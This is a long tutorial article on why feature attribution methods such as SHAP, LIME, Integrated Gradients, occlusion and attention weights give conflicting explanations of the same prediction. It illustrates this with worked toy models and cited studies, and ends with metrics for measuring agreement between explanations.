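# When Interpretability Methods Conflict: How Often Attribution Methods Disagree, Why, and What to Do About It

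## What an attribution method reports

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model, such as a refused loan, by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to it. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and people now use them in medicine, finance, law and the earth sciences. Two methods often give different results for the same prediction. One may rank income first and the other age, or both may rank income first but give it opposite signs, so that it counts for the applicant in one result and against the applicant in the other.

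### Models, features and scores

Attribution methods treat a model as a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns one number. Each number in the list is a feature, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel, and the output is the prediction, such as a probability of default or tomorrow's temperature. Training adjusts the function's internal parameters until its outputs fit a large body of examples. If the model is a short weighted sum, anyone can see how it works by reading the weights. A neural network with millions of parameters can't be understood this way, which is why people use attribution methods.

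*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the usual notation. An input x has d features, the model's output is f(x), and the attribution method returns d numbers, one per feature. Each number is an attribution, and the whole list is the explanation. A positive attribution usually means that the feature raised the prediction and a negative one that it lowered it, though some methods keep only the size.

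These methods are post hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and don't change the model. They are also local, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls the two perspectives complementary. For example, most loan files contain no bankruptcy, so a bankruptcy flag may have little effect on the average prediction but still decide the outcome for the few applicants who have one.

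An attribution describes the model rather than the world. If postcode gets a high attribution score in a credit model, the model relies on postcode, but moving house would not necessarily make someone a better borrower. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that people rarely state these assumptions.

### Compared with what

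Measuring how much a feature mattered requires a baseline to compare the input with. The baseline can be all zeros, the population average, a sample of training examples, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Many methods divide the difference between the prediction for the input and the prediction for the baseline among the features, so that the attributions add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness.

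The choice of baseline can change the explanation. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, and both equal 1, so the prediction is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both calculations are correct, and the attributions sum to 1 in each.

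Closely tied to the baseline is the removal rule. Many methods estimate what the model would have predicted without a feature, but most models cannot run with a hole in the input, so something has to fill it. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists three conventions:

- a fixed baseline value;
- random draws from the data at large, whatever the remaining features are;
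- random draws that fit the remaining features.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To measure the effect of the payment history, SHAP hides it, substitutes the payment histories of other people from a background dataset, and averages the resulting predictions. Substitute values drawn without regard to the remaining features can create people who do not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and how a model will treat them is hard to know. Drawing values that fit the remaining features avoids this, but requires estimating which values fit. The two approaches are guaranteed to give the same scores only when the features are independent of one another, which they rarely are in real data.

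Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove features, which output to examine (such as the prediction or the model's error), and how to summarize each feature's influence. The options for each choice can be combined freely, and they built more than 60 new methods by doing so. Methods that differ in only one choice can still conflict. Two well-known methods, Occlusion and PredDiff, both remove one feature at a time and record the change in the prediction, but Occlusion replaces the feature with zero, while PredDiff uses values that fit the rest of the input.

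### The main families

Gradient methods compute how fast the prediction changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Path-integral methods, the best known of which is Integrated Gradients, add up these gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Perturbation methods such as occlusion alter or blank out part of the input, rerun the model and record how the prediction changes. Surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model to the complex model's outputs on altered inputs near the original, and report the simple model's coefficients. Shapley-value methods, including SHAP, use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and average the effect of adding a feature over all possible sets of the other features. Many language models also compute attention weights, which set how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others, and some researchers read these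 weights as importance scores. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions that practice and presents gradient and occlusion methods, among others, as alternatives.

The boundaries are loose. Covert and colleagues, for example, count LIME, SHAP and occlusion all as removal methods.

### The simplest conflict

Two attribution methods can conflict even on a simple linear model. Suppose the model is f = 2a + 0.5b and the input is a = 1 and b = 10, so the prediction is 7. The gradient is 2 for a and 0.5 for b, so a ranks first. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 2 for a and 5 for b, so b ranks first.

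Both are correct. The gradient measures sensitivity, so it shows that one more unit of a would raise the prediction four times as much as one more unit of b. Gradient times input measures contribution. Here, b supplied 5 of the 7 points that separate the prediction for this input from the prediction for an input of zeros.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the gradient and choose the second. But suppose that person has already put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The first then accounts for $105,000 of the final sum and the second for $10,000. Which ranking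 is right depends on whether the person wants to know where to put the next dollar or how much each investment contributes to the total.

Contribution depends on the baseline even for a linear model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows that a feature's SHAP attribution in such a model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If a averages 0 and b averages 9 in the population, their contributions become 2 and 0.5, and a ranks first again. Sensitivity depends on units instead. Recording b in tens changes its value to 1 and its weight to 5, so the gradient now ranks b first, although neither the model nor the input has really changed. The contribution of b measured from zero is still 5.

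Papers use inconsistent terms for sensitivity and contribution. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", but most of the field uses "local" for explanations of one prediction and "global" for explanations of a whole dataset. *The elephant in the interpretability room* uses "saliency" for contribution, while Higgs and colleagues use it for the plain gradient. The two notions are nonetheless different, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that no list with one score per feature can satisfy both, even for linear models.

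This conflict also occurs in models that are far from linear. Higgs and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic, weather-like behaviour, and compared seven attribution methods on it. The plain gradient and the methods akin to gradient times input were close to uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02 when signs were included. Because the equations are known, the team could also derive from the physics what each family of methods should report, and each physical reference was closest to the family it was built to match. A system with three inputs and known equations is an unusually easy test, but the results make it hard to attribute the conflict to some of the methods being broken.

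### Why people run several methods

People who use attribution methods typically have no ground truth for how much each feature mattered, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, so they can't check an explanation directly. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction. It is natural to hope that agreement between methods can substitute for ground truth. If SHAP and LIME both rank salary above credit score, then perhaps salary did matter more.

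One question this hope raises is whether attribution methods commonly agree. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that nobody should assume they do, since the methods have different mathematical objectives. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) includes an illustration in which four methods give contradictory explanations of a single diabetes prediction.

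When two attribution methods agree, their agreement may not be evidence that they are correct, because they may be nearly the same calculation. Ancona and colleagues proved that in networks built only from ReLUs, a common type of unit, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that passes the prediction backwards through the network, layer by layer) is equivalent to gradient times input. Someone who ran both on such a network would learn nothing new about the model from seeing them match.

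The second reason is that "correct" can mean either that an explanation accurately reports what the model relies on or that the model is right to rely on it, and agreement bears only on the first. Several methods may correctly report that a model relies on a feature it should not use. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of models that detect poultry disease from sound, points out that a spurious feature such as constant background noise can produce high agreement between methods and so look trustworthy. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations side by side, says that agreement can raise confidence in an explanation but does not make the model accurate, fair or causally valid.

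### Three kinds of disagreement

People use "disagreement" for three different situations, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One attribution method can give different explanations for two models that make the same prediction. Thackshanaramana compared SHAP explanations from pairs of models across 24 datasets, using only cases where the models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For some criminal defendants whom both models rated high-risk, a tree-based model ranked prior convictions first and a logistic regression ranked age first. Models that agree on a yes-or-no class can still differ in their underlying scores and in their outputs on the altered inputs SHAP uses, so each explanation may be true of its own model. Retraining alone can also change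 the explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites work by Watson and colleagues in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations shifted with the network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples.

Many attribution methods rely on random sampling, so running the same method twice can give different answers. Hwang and colleagues describe a refused loan for which one run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run on the same model and applicant gave savings, checking account status and credit history. How often this happens varies widely. With one type of neural network and a background sample of 100 people, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs on one large credit dataset, while on two smaller datasets it stayed the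 same in about 96 to 97% of runs. Larger samples generally reduce this disagreement but take more computing time.

Comparing two methods on one model keeps the model, input and prediction fixed and changes only the method. This is conflict in the strict sense, and the linear example is a pure case: it has one model and no randomness, so retraining or extra sampling cannot make the two rankings agree. Real cases are rarely this simple. Comparing a single run of SHAP with a single run of LIME mixes the difference between the methods with random variation from each method's sampling. The only way to separate the two is to keep the model fixed and run each method several times.

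## What each method measures and what it misses

A linear model is enough to separate sensitivity from contribution, but it hides most of the other ways in which attribution methods go wrong, because its slopes never change and its features never interact. A model with four features shows much more:

f = 4a(1 − a) + 0.6b + min(1, c + d)

Think of it as a toy model of crop yield. Fertiliser, a, raises the yield up to a dose of 0.5, and beyond that each extra bit lowers it. Sunlight, b, adds 0.6 per unit. Rain and irrigation, c and d, both supply water, and the crop can use only one unit in total. The field to explain has a = 0.7, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0.5, so the model predicts 0.84 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.44. The baseline is all zeros, for which the model predicts 0. Five methods give these attributions:

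| Method | a (fertiliser) | b (sunlight) | c (rain) | d (irrigation) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.44 |
| Shapley values | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.44 |

All five methods agree on b (sunlight), partly by coincidence. Sunlight has a constant slope and does not interact with any other feature, so every way of measuring its contribution gives 0.6 × 1. The gradient is the slope alone, so it matches the rest only because b equals 1. The methods disagree on the other three features, and the signs and zeros in their scores have several causes.

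### Slopes at one point

The gradient attribution of a feature is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the prediction at the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified this measure by noting that an image classifier is far from linear overall but approximately linear close to any one image, with the gradient as the weights of the linear approximation. A pixel with a large gradient therefore needs only a small change to change the score a lot. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, so they used the largest absolute slope of the three, which gives one number per pixel but discards the sign.

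For fertiliser the slope is 4 − 8a, which is −1.6 at a = 0.7. It is negative because the field is already past the best dose, so a farmer who added a little more would lower the yield. The zeros for rain and irrigation are also correct as slopes. The crop has 1.5 units of water and can use only one, so slightly more or less of either makes no difference. But removing all the water would lower the yield by 1, and the gradient does not show this.

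This blind spot is saturation, where a feature has had its full effect and the function has gone flat. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used nearly the same capped sum to motivate DeepLIFT, which compares each unit of the network with its value on a reference input. Saturation doesn't always make the gradient exactly zero. Sarpong and Commey give the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. A gradient near zero can therefore mean either that a feature is irrelevant or that it has already had its full effect, and the gradient alone doesn't show which.

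A language model receives each token, a word or a piece of one, as a long vector, so the gradient for a token is also a vector, and researchers must choose how to reduce it to one score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient's length. Because a length is never negative, a token that counts against the predicted word can score as high as one that counts for it. The scores also depend on which aspect of the output researchers differentiate. The paper compares the score of one candidate word, the whole distribution over next words, and the model's confidence. In tests on six language models and two datasets, the scores based on the distribution and on confidence beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 settings.

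Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, estimates how much each input contributes to the output. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input is set to zero. It therefore estimates the effect of occluding the input with zero, without rerunning the model. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this gives the method an implicit baseline of zeros, which the user may not have chosen deliberately.

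The estimate is exact for sunlight but badly wrong for fertiliser. It extends the slope at a = 0.7 in a straight line back to zero, which implies that an unfertilised field would yield 1.12 more. The field would actually yield 0.84 less, because the slope changes sign at a = 0.5. The zeros for water remain, because a slope of zero times any amount of rain is zero.

Multiplying by the input also gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black pixels have the value 0, gradient times input can never highlight the ball, however much the classifier relies on it.

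### Averaging out the noise

Plain gradient maps of images tend to look like static. Smilkov and colleagues followed the slopes for a single pixel while altering the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The slopes changed significantly even though the network classified every version correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

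SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ, where each ε is a fresh draw from N(0, σ²)

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input gave the best visual balance when the noise was 10% to 20% of the input's range, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Sarpong and Commey show that, with enough samples, this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, so it measures sensitivity over a neighbourhood of the input instead of at one point.

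In the field example, suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and SmoothGrad uses 20% noise. Fertiliser stays at −1.6 because its slope changes at a steady rate, so the effects of noisy copies above and below 0.7 cancel out. Rain and irrigation each rise from 0 to about 0.04 because about 4% of the noisy copies have less than one unit of water. At 10% noise, both are practically zero. SmoothGrad helps when slopes are jagged, but saturation remains wherever the flat region is wider than the noise.

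The noise also produces impossible inputs. Sunlight and rain are both at the top of their range here, so half the draws for each fall above it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a source of extra noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, with a share as high as 12.6% by its own measure.

Even the sign of a SmoothGrad score depends on the implementation. The original formula averages signed gradients, whereas Sarpong and Commey write it as an average of absolute values. With 20% noise, the absolute version gives fertiliser about 1.9, so two programs that both use the name SmoothGrad can return −1.6 and 1.9 for the same feature. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for photographs, where the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always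 white in their dataset.

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* judges its maps by appearance because there was no ground truth for checking whether a smoother map is also more accurate. It also acknowledges that the scattered pixels in the plain gradient might accurately show what the network uses.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves every feature along a straight line at once. A feature's attribution is the distance it travels times its average slope on the way:

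IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the baseline and at the input. This holds because integrating the gradient along the path between them gives the total change in output. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in output, the calculation needs more steps.

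Rain and irrigation now get nonzero scores. At a fraction α of the way along the path, the field has 1.5α units of water, so it reaches the cap two-thirds of the way. The slope for both rain and irrigation is 1 until then and 0 afterwards, so it averages 2/3. Rain changes by 1 along the path, so its score is 1 × 2/3, or about 0.667. Irrigation changes by 0.5, so its score is about 0.333.

The effect of fertiliser on yield changes sign. Its slope falls steadily from 4 at zero fertiliser to −1.6 at 0.7, averaging 1.2, so the net effect is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. The first 0.5 of fertiliser added 1 to the yield, and the last 0.2 reduced it by 0.16. Adding more would reduce the yield further, even though the net effect is positive.

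If the baseline for fertiliser moves from 0 to 0.5, the best dose, and nothing else changes, Integrated Gradients gives fertiliser −0.16 (a distance of 0.2 times an average slope of −0.8). The attribution is negative because the actual dose is worse than the best dose, even though it is better than no fertiliser. The other attributions stay the same, and the total falls to 1.44 because the baseline prediction has risen to 1.

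With a baseline of 0.3, the attribution is 0 because doses of 0.3 and 0.7 both add 0.84 to the yield, although a small change in the dose still has a large effect. Occlusion and Shapley values would also change with the baseline, to −0.16 and then to 0, because fertiliser does not interact with the other features. Switching between these three methods therefore cannot remove the dependence on the baseline.

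Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a prediction near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. But a feature that equals its baseline value doesn't change between the baseline and the input, so it gets no attribution. A black baseline therefore gives black objects no attribution, just as gradient times input does. Sarpong and Commey consider the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They also cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero to an average baseline can reverse the sign of most features' attributions.

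The straight line is also a choice. Any other path between the same endpoints gives the same total but may divide it differently. If the path brings in all the rain first and then the irrigation, rain gets 1 and irrigation gets 0. In the opposite order, each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. However, it may pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model's slopes mean little.

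### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion scores a feature by how far the prediction drops without it:

Occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested image classifiers by covering part of the picture and recording how the output changed. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and its result is easy to understand as what the prediction loses when one feature is removed and everything else stays the same.

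Removing all the fertiliser lowers the output by 0.84, which matches the Integrated Gradients score. Removing the rain leaves half a unit of water, so rain gets 0.5. The gradient gave rain 0, but removing a whole unit is a large enough change to leave the flat region. Irrigation still gets 0, this time because the rain alone supplies all the water the crop can use.

Redundancy can also hide both features at once. If d were also 1, removing either source would change nothing and both would score 0, even though water adds 1 to the yield. Likewise, if a film review says "terrible" twice, deleting either copy may not change the prediction. The occlusion scores for the field sum to 1.94 rather than 2.44 because they leave out the 0.5 of water that either source could have supplied. Removing rain and irrigation together gives the full 1, so whether a redundant feature gets a nonzero score can depend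 on the patch size or how features are grouped.

A second weakness is that the altered inputs may be unrealistic. If every rainless field in the training data had full irrigation, a trained network's prediction for a field with no rain and half a unit of irrigation would be what Sarpong and Commey call extrapolation. A large drop in the prediction may show only that the altered input is unusual, and a small drop may be an accident. LIME and KernelSHAP are more exposed to this problem because they remove many features at once.

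### Fitting a simpler model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It creates many altered copies of the input by removing random sets of features, runs the model on all of them, and fits a weighted sum g to the results. For images, the features are patches of similar pixels, and removing a patch means turning it grey. For text, the features are words. LIME chooses g to minimise

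Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the original, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Ω keeps g simple, usually by limiting it to K features. The weights in g are the attributions, so LIME estimates which short weighted sum best imitates the model when parts of the input are missing.

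With four features there are only 16 possible copies, so the fit can use them all. Take the number of missing features as the squared distance and set no limit on K. Fertiliser and sunlight then get 0.84 and 0.6 at any kernel width. The scores for water depend on it:

| Kernel width σ | c (rain) | d (irrigation) |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Very wide | 0.75 | 0.25 |

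With a very narrow kernel, LIME counts only copies with one feature missing, so it gives the same results as occlusion. A very wide kernel counts all copies equally and in this example reproduces the Shapley values, but only because no more than two features interact. Changing the kernel width, which many users leave at its default, can therefore shift LIME's results from those of occlusion to the Shapley values. A limit of K = 3 features would drop irrigation from the list, and its absence would then be due to the limit rather than the model.

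The word "local" in LIME's full name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, can also mislead. In this setup, a nearby input is one with few features missing, whereas for the gradient it is one with every feature changed very slightly. LIME's fit uses fertiliser only at 0 and 0.7, so it cannot detect the peak in between. Neither can occlusion or single-baseline Shapley values. Integrated Gradients passes through the peak but gives only the net effect. All four methods give +0.84, and none shows that more fertiliser would lower the yield.

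Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, even the best weighted sum may imitate it poorly. They suggested measuring how well g fits and reporting this with the explanation. They also described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in the fitting process that users should not overlook.

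Other methods besides LIME can also be described as fitting a simpler model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight common methods, including the gradient, as linear fits that differ in where and how they match the model.

### Averaging over every order

Occlusion removes a feature while all the others are present. Shapley values also count what the feature adds when others are missing. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are present, and let M be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

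φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factorials have a simple meaning. Imagine adding the features one by one in a random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i, so the Shapley value is the average effect of adding i over all orders.

Only two orders matter for water. If rain comes first, it adds 1 and irrigation adds nothing. If irrigation comes first, it adds 0.5 and rain adds the other 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for irrigation. Irrigation gets credit even though switching it off would change nothing, because it would have mattered if there had been no rain. A farmer deciding whether to switch off the pump needs occlusion's score of 0, while someone dividing the credit for the harvest might reasonably prefer 0.25.

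Integrated Gradients gave 0.667 and 0.333 instead, because it brings in both sources at the same time. The two methods can differ by much more. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the feature that limits the output, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, call preferring either result somewhat subjective.

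Calculating Shapley values exactly requires 2ᴹ sets, which is more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, estimates them with a regression like LIME's. It drops the penalty Ω and changes the weights. An altered copy with s of the M features present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

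where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With four features, a copy that has one or three present gets 0.25, and a copy that has two gets 0.125. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, which forces the fit to be exact for those two copies and so guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that, over all possible copies, this regression gives exactly the Shapley values. LIME's weights carry no such guarantee. With σ = 1, its attributions for the field sum to 2.21 instead of 2.44.

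A copy with almost every feature missing thus counts as much as one with almost every feature present. Because the explanation depends on inputs far from the original, the choice of replacement values is especially important. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using replacements that fit the features still present, but their practical approximation assumes that features are independent. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that this assumption can produce very wrong explanations when features are correlated, even for a simple linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to draw replacement values that fit the remaining features.

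For models built from decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values exactly in reasonable time, without the random variation that sampling introduces. According to Sarpong and Commey, it still offers a choice of two removal rules, so exact calculation doesn't settle what a missing feature means.

### Passing signals back through the network

Three older or more specialised methods use a network's internal structure, and the results of two of them can depend on how the network was built. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient by passing a signal backwards from the output, but adds a rule at each ReLU, a unit that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The signal stops if the unit's input was negative, as in an ordinary gradient, and also if the signal itself is negative.

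Two small networks show what this rule does. For non-negative amounts of water, both of these equal min(1, c + d):

- 1 − ReLU(1 − c − d)
- ReLU(c + d) − ReLU(c + d − 1)

The two networks make identical predictions for every possible field, but guided backpropagation can give them different attributions. When rain is 1 and irrigation is 0.5, the ordinary gradient is 0 for both features in both networks. Guided backpropagation also gives 0 for both features in the first network, where the only ReLU is off. In the second network, it keeps the +1 signal through the first ReLU but discards the −1 signal that would have cancelled it, so rain and irrigation each get 1.

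Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to satisfy "implementation invariance", meaning that networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. They regard violating it as a serious fault. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad and SHAP meet the requirement, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not.

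Discarding negative signals also hides evidence against a prediction. People liked guided backpropagation for its sharp maps, which Smilkov and colleagues found to be the sharpest of the four methods they compared. But in their comparison it often failed on images with uniform backgrounds and was the worst at telling two objects in the same picture apart. Randomisation checks raise a more basic doubt about the method, because its maps look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

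In the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, a unit j divides its relevance (its part of the prediction) among its inputs, and input i gets the share

xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ

where w is the weight of a connection and the sum runs over all the unit's inputs. The total stays constant from layer to layer. Since this rule is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks, it has the same blind spot. If the rule treats the constants in the two small networks above as inputs, the constants absorb all the relevance and both sources of water get 0. Other rules add a small number to the denominator for stability or give positive contributions extra weight, and people often use different rules in different layers. Each combination can give a different explanation, so "LRP" alone does not identify a method.

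Grad-CAM works on image networks and locates regions instead of scoring pixels. It uses a late layer made up of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image the network has detected some pattern. For a chosen class, each map Aᵏ gets a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over all positions in the map. The result is

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The final ReLU removes any region that counts against the class, and the coarse grid blurs fine detail. Averaging can also lose information. Suppose a map has two positions, with gradients of +1 and −1. Its weight is 0, so it disappears from the result, even if the pattern was strong at the first position and weak at the second. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging for this reason and gives less smooth maps.

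### Attention weights

The toy model has no attention, so it can't illustrate attention weights. In a language model, an attention layer updates each position in the text by mixing in information from the others. It gives each position j a weight αⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and outputs

Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is a vector calculated from the contents of position j. The weight describes how much of vⱼ goes into the mixture. It does not describe what vⱼ contains or what later layers do with it.

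Suppose each vⱼ is a single number. One word has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 1. The output is 0.3, all of it from the second word, but a ranking by attention places the first word higher. If both words had the value 1, the output would be 1 however the layer divided its attention between them. Researchers have similarly found that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction in trained models. Sarpong and Commey conclude from this work that the prediction does not determine a unique set of weights. They also report Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that attention can still be one plausible explanation, provided someone tests whether it holds for the model in question.

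Real models have multiple layers and parallel attention units, called heads, each with its own weights. After the first layer, a position already contains information from other words, so attention to that position is no longer attention to only the word that started there. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by combining the weights across layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the information a position keeps from itself, then multiplies the resulting matrices together. It still leaves out the vectors vⱼ. Liu and colleagues say that attention-based scores, including rollout, are intuitive and take little compute but can be misleading, because they do not directly measure how much a token influences the output.

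### The methods side by side

| Method | Question answered | Settings to choose | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the prediction change if this feature changes slightly? | Output to explain; signed or absolute values | Saturation; noisy slopes |
| Gradient times input | What would the feature contribute if the current slope held all the way to zero? | Output to explain; what zero stands for in the data | Saturation; slopes that reverse; features with the value 0 |
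| SmoothGrad | What is the average slope among nearby inputs? | Noise level; number of samples; signed or absolute values | Flat regions wider than the noise; out-of-range samples |
| Integrated Gradients | How much does each feature add as all of them move together from the baseline to the input? | Baseline; path; number of steps | Features equal to their baseline; gains and losses that cancel; unrealistic inputs on the path |
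| Occlusion | What does the prediction lose without this feature alone? | Replacement value; patch size or grouping | Redundant features; unrealistic altered inputs |
| LIME | Which short weighted sum best imitates the model when parts of the input are missing? | Features; replacement value; kernel width; number of samples; maximum number of features | Interactions; sampling variation; unrealistic altered inputs |
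| KernelSHAP | What does the feature add on average, over all orders of adding features? | Background data; removal rule; number of samples | Correlated features; unrealistic altered inputs; credit for features the prediction could do without |
| Attention weights | How much does a layer draw on each position? | Layers and heads; way of combining them | What the information contains and how later layers use it |
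| Grad-CAM | Which regions of the image support this class? | Layer; class | Fine detail; evidence against the class; gradients that cancel |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels raise the output through positive signals alone? | Output to explain | Evidence against the prediction; dependence on how the network is built |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | How much of the prediction reaches each feature when every layer shares it out backwards? | Rule for each layer | Saturation under the basic rule; dependence on the rules and on how the network is built |

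## Measuring how far two explanations agree

Krishna and colleagues based their measures of agreement on what practitioners call a conflict. They held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Nearly all routinely ran several methods, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The team recruited through the mailing lists of explainability groups, whose members already cared about the subject, so these figures may not hold for data scientists in general.

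The interviewees counted four things as a conflict:

- different features at the top of the list (21 of 25), where "the top" usually meant the first 5 to 10;
- a different order among the top features (18);
- opposite signs (19), for instance on a past bankruptcy;
- a different order between particular features they cared about (16), such as salary and credit score.

Almost none of the 25 compared the numbers themselves, and 24 held that values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a fitted model while SHAP divides up a prediction. They are right about a gradient and a Shapley value, which have different units. But in the crop example, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are all amounts of yield, so they can be compared if they share a baseline. In that case, discarding the numbers loses information.

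### Six measures, and Kendall's tau

Four of the measures from the interviews look only at the top-k features, ranked by absolute size. Each is a fraction of k:

- **Feature agreement** counts the features that appear in both top-k lists.
- **Rank agreement** counts those that also hold the same rank in both.
- **Sign agreement** counts those that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** counts those that match in both rank and sign.

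The other two apply to any set of n features the user chooses, including all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ Dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where Dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Many papers on language models use Kendall's tau instead. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) applies the basic formula to rankings, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so reporting both adds no information.

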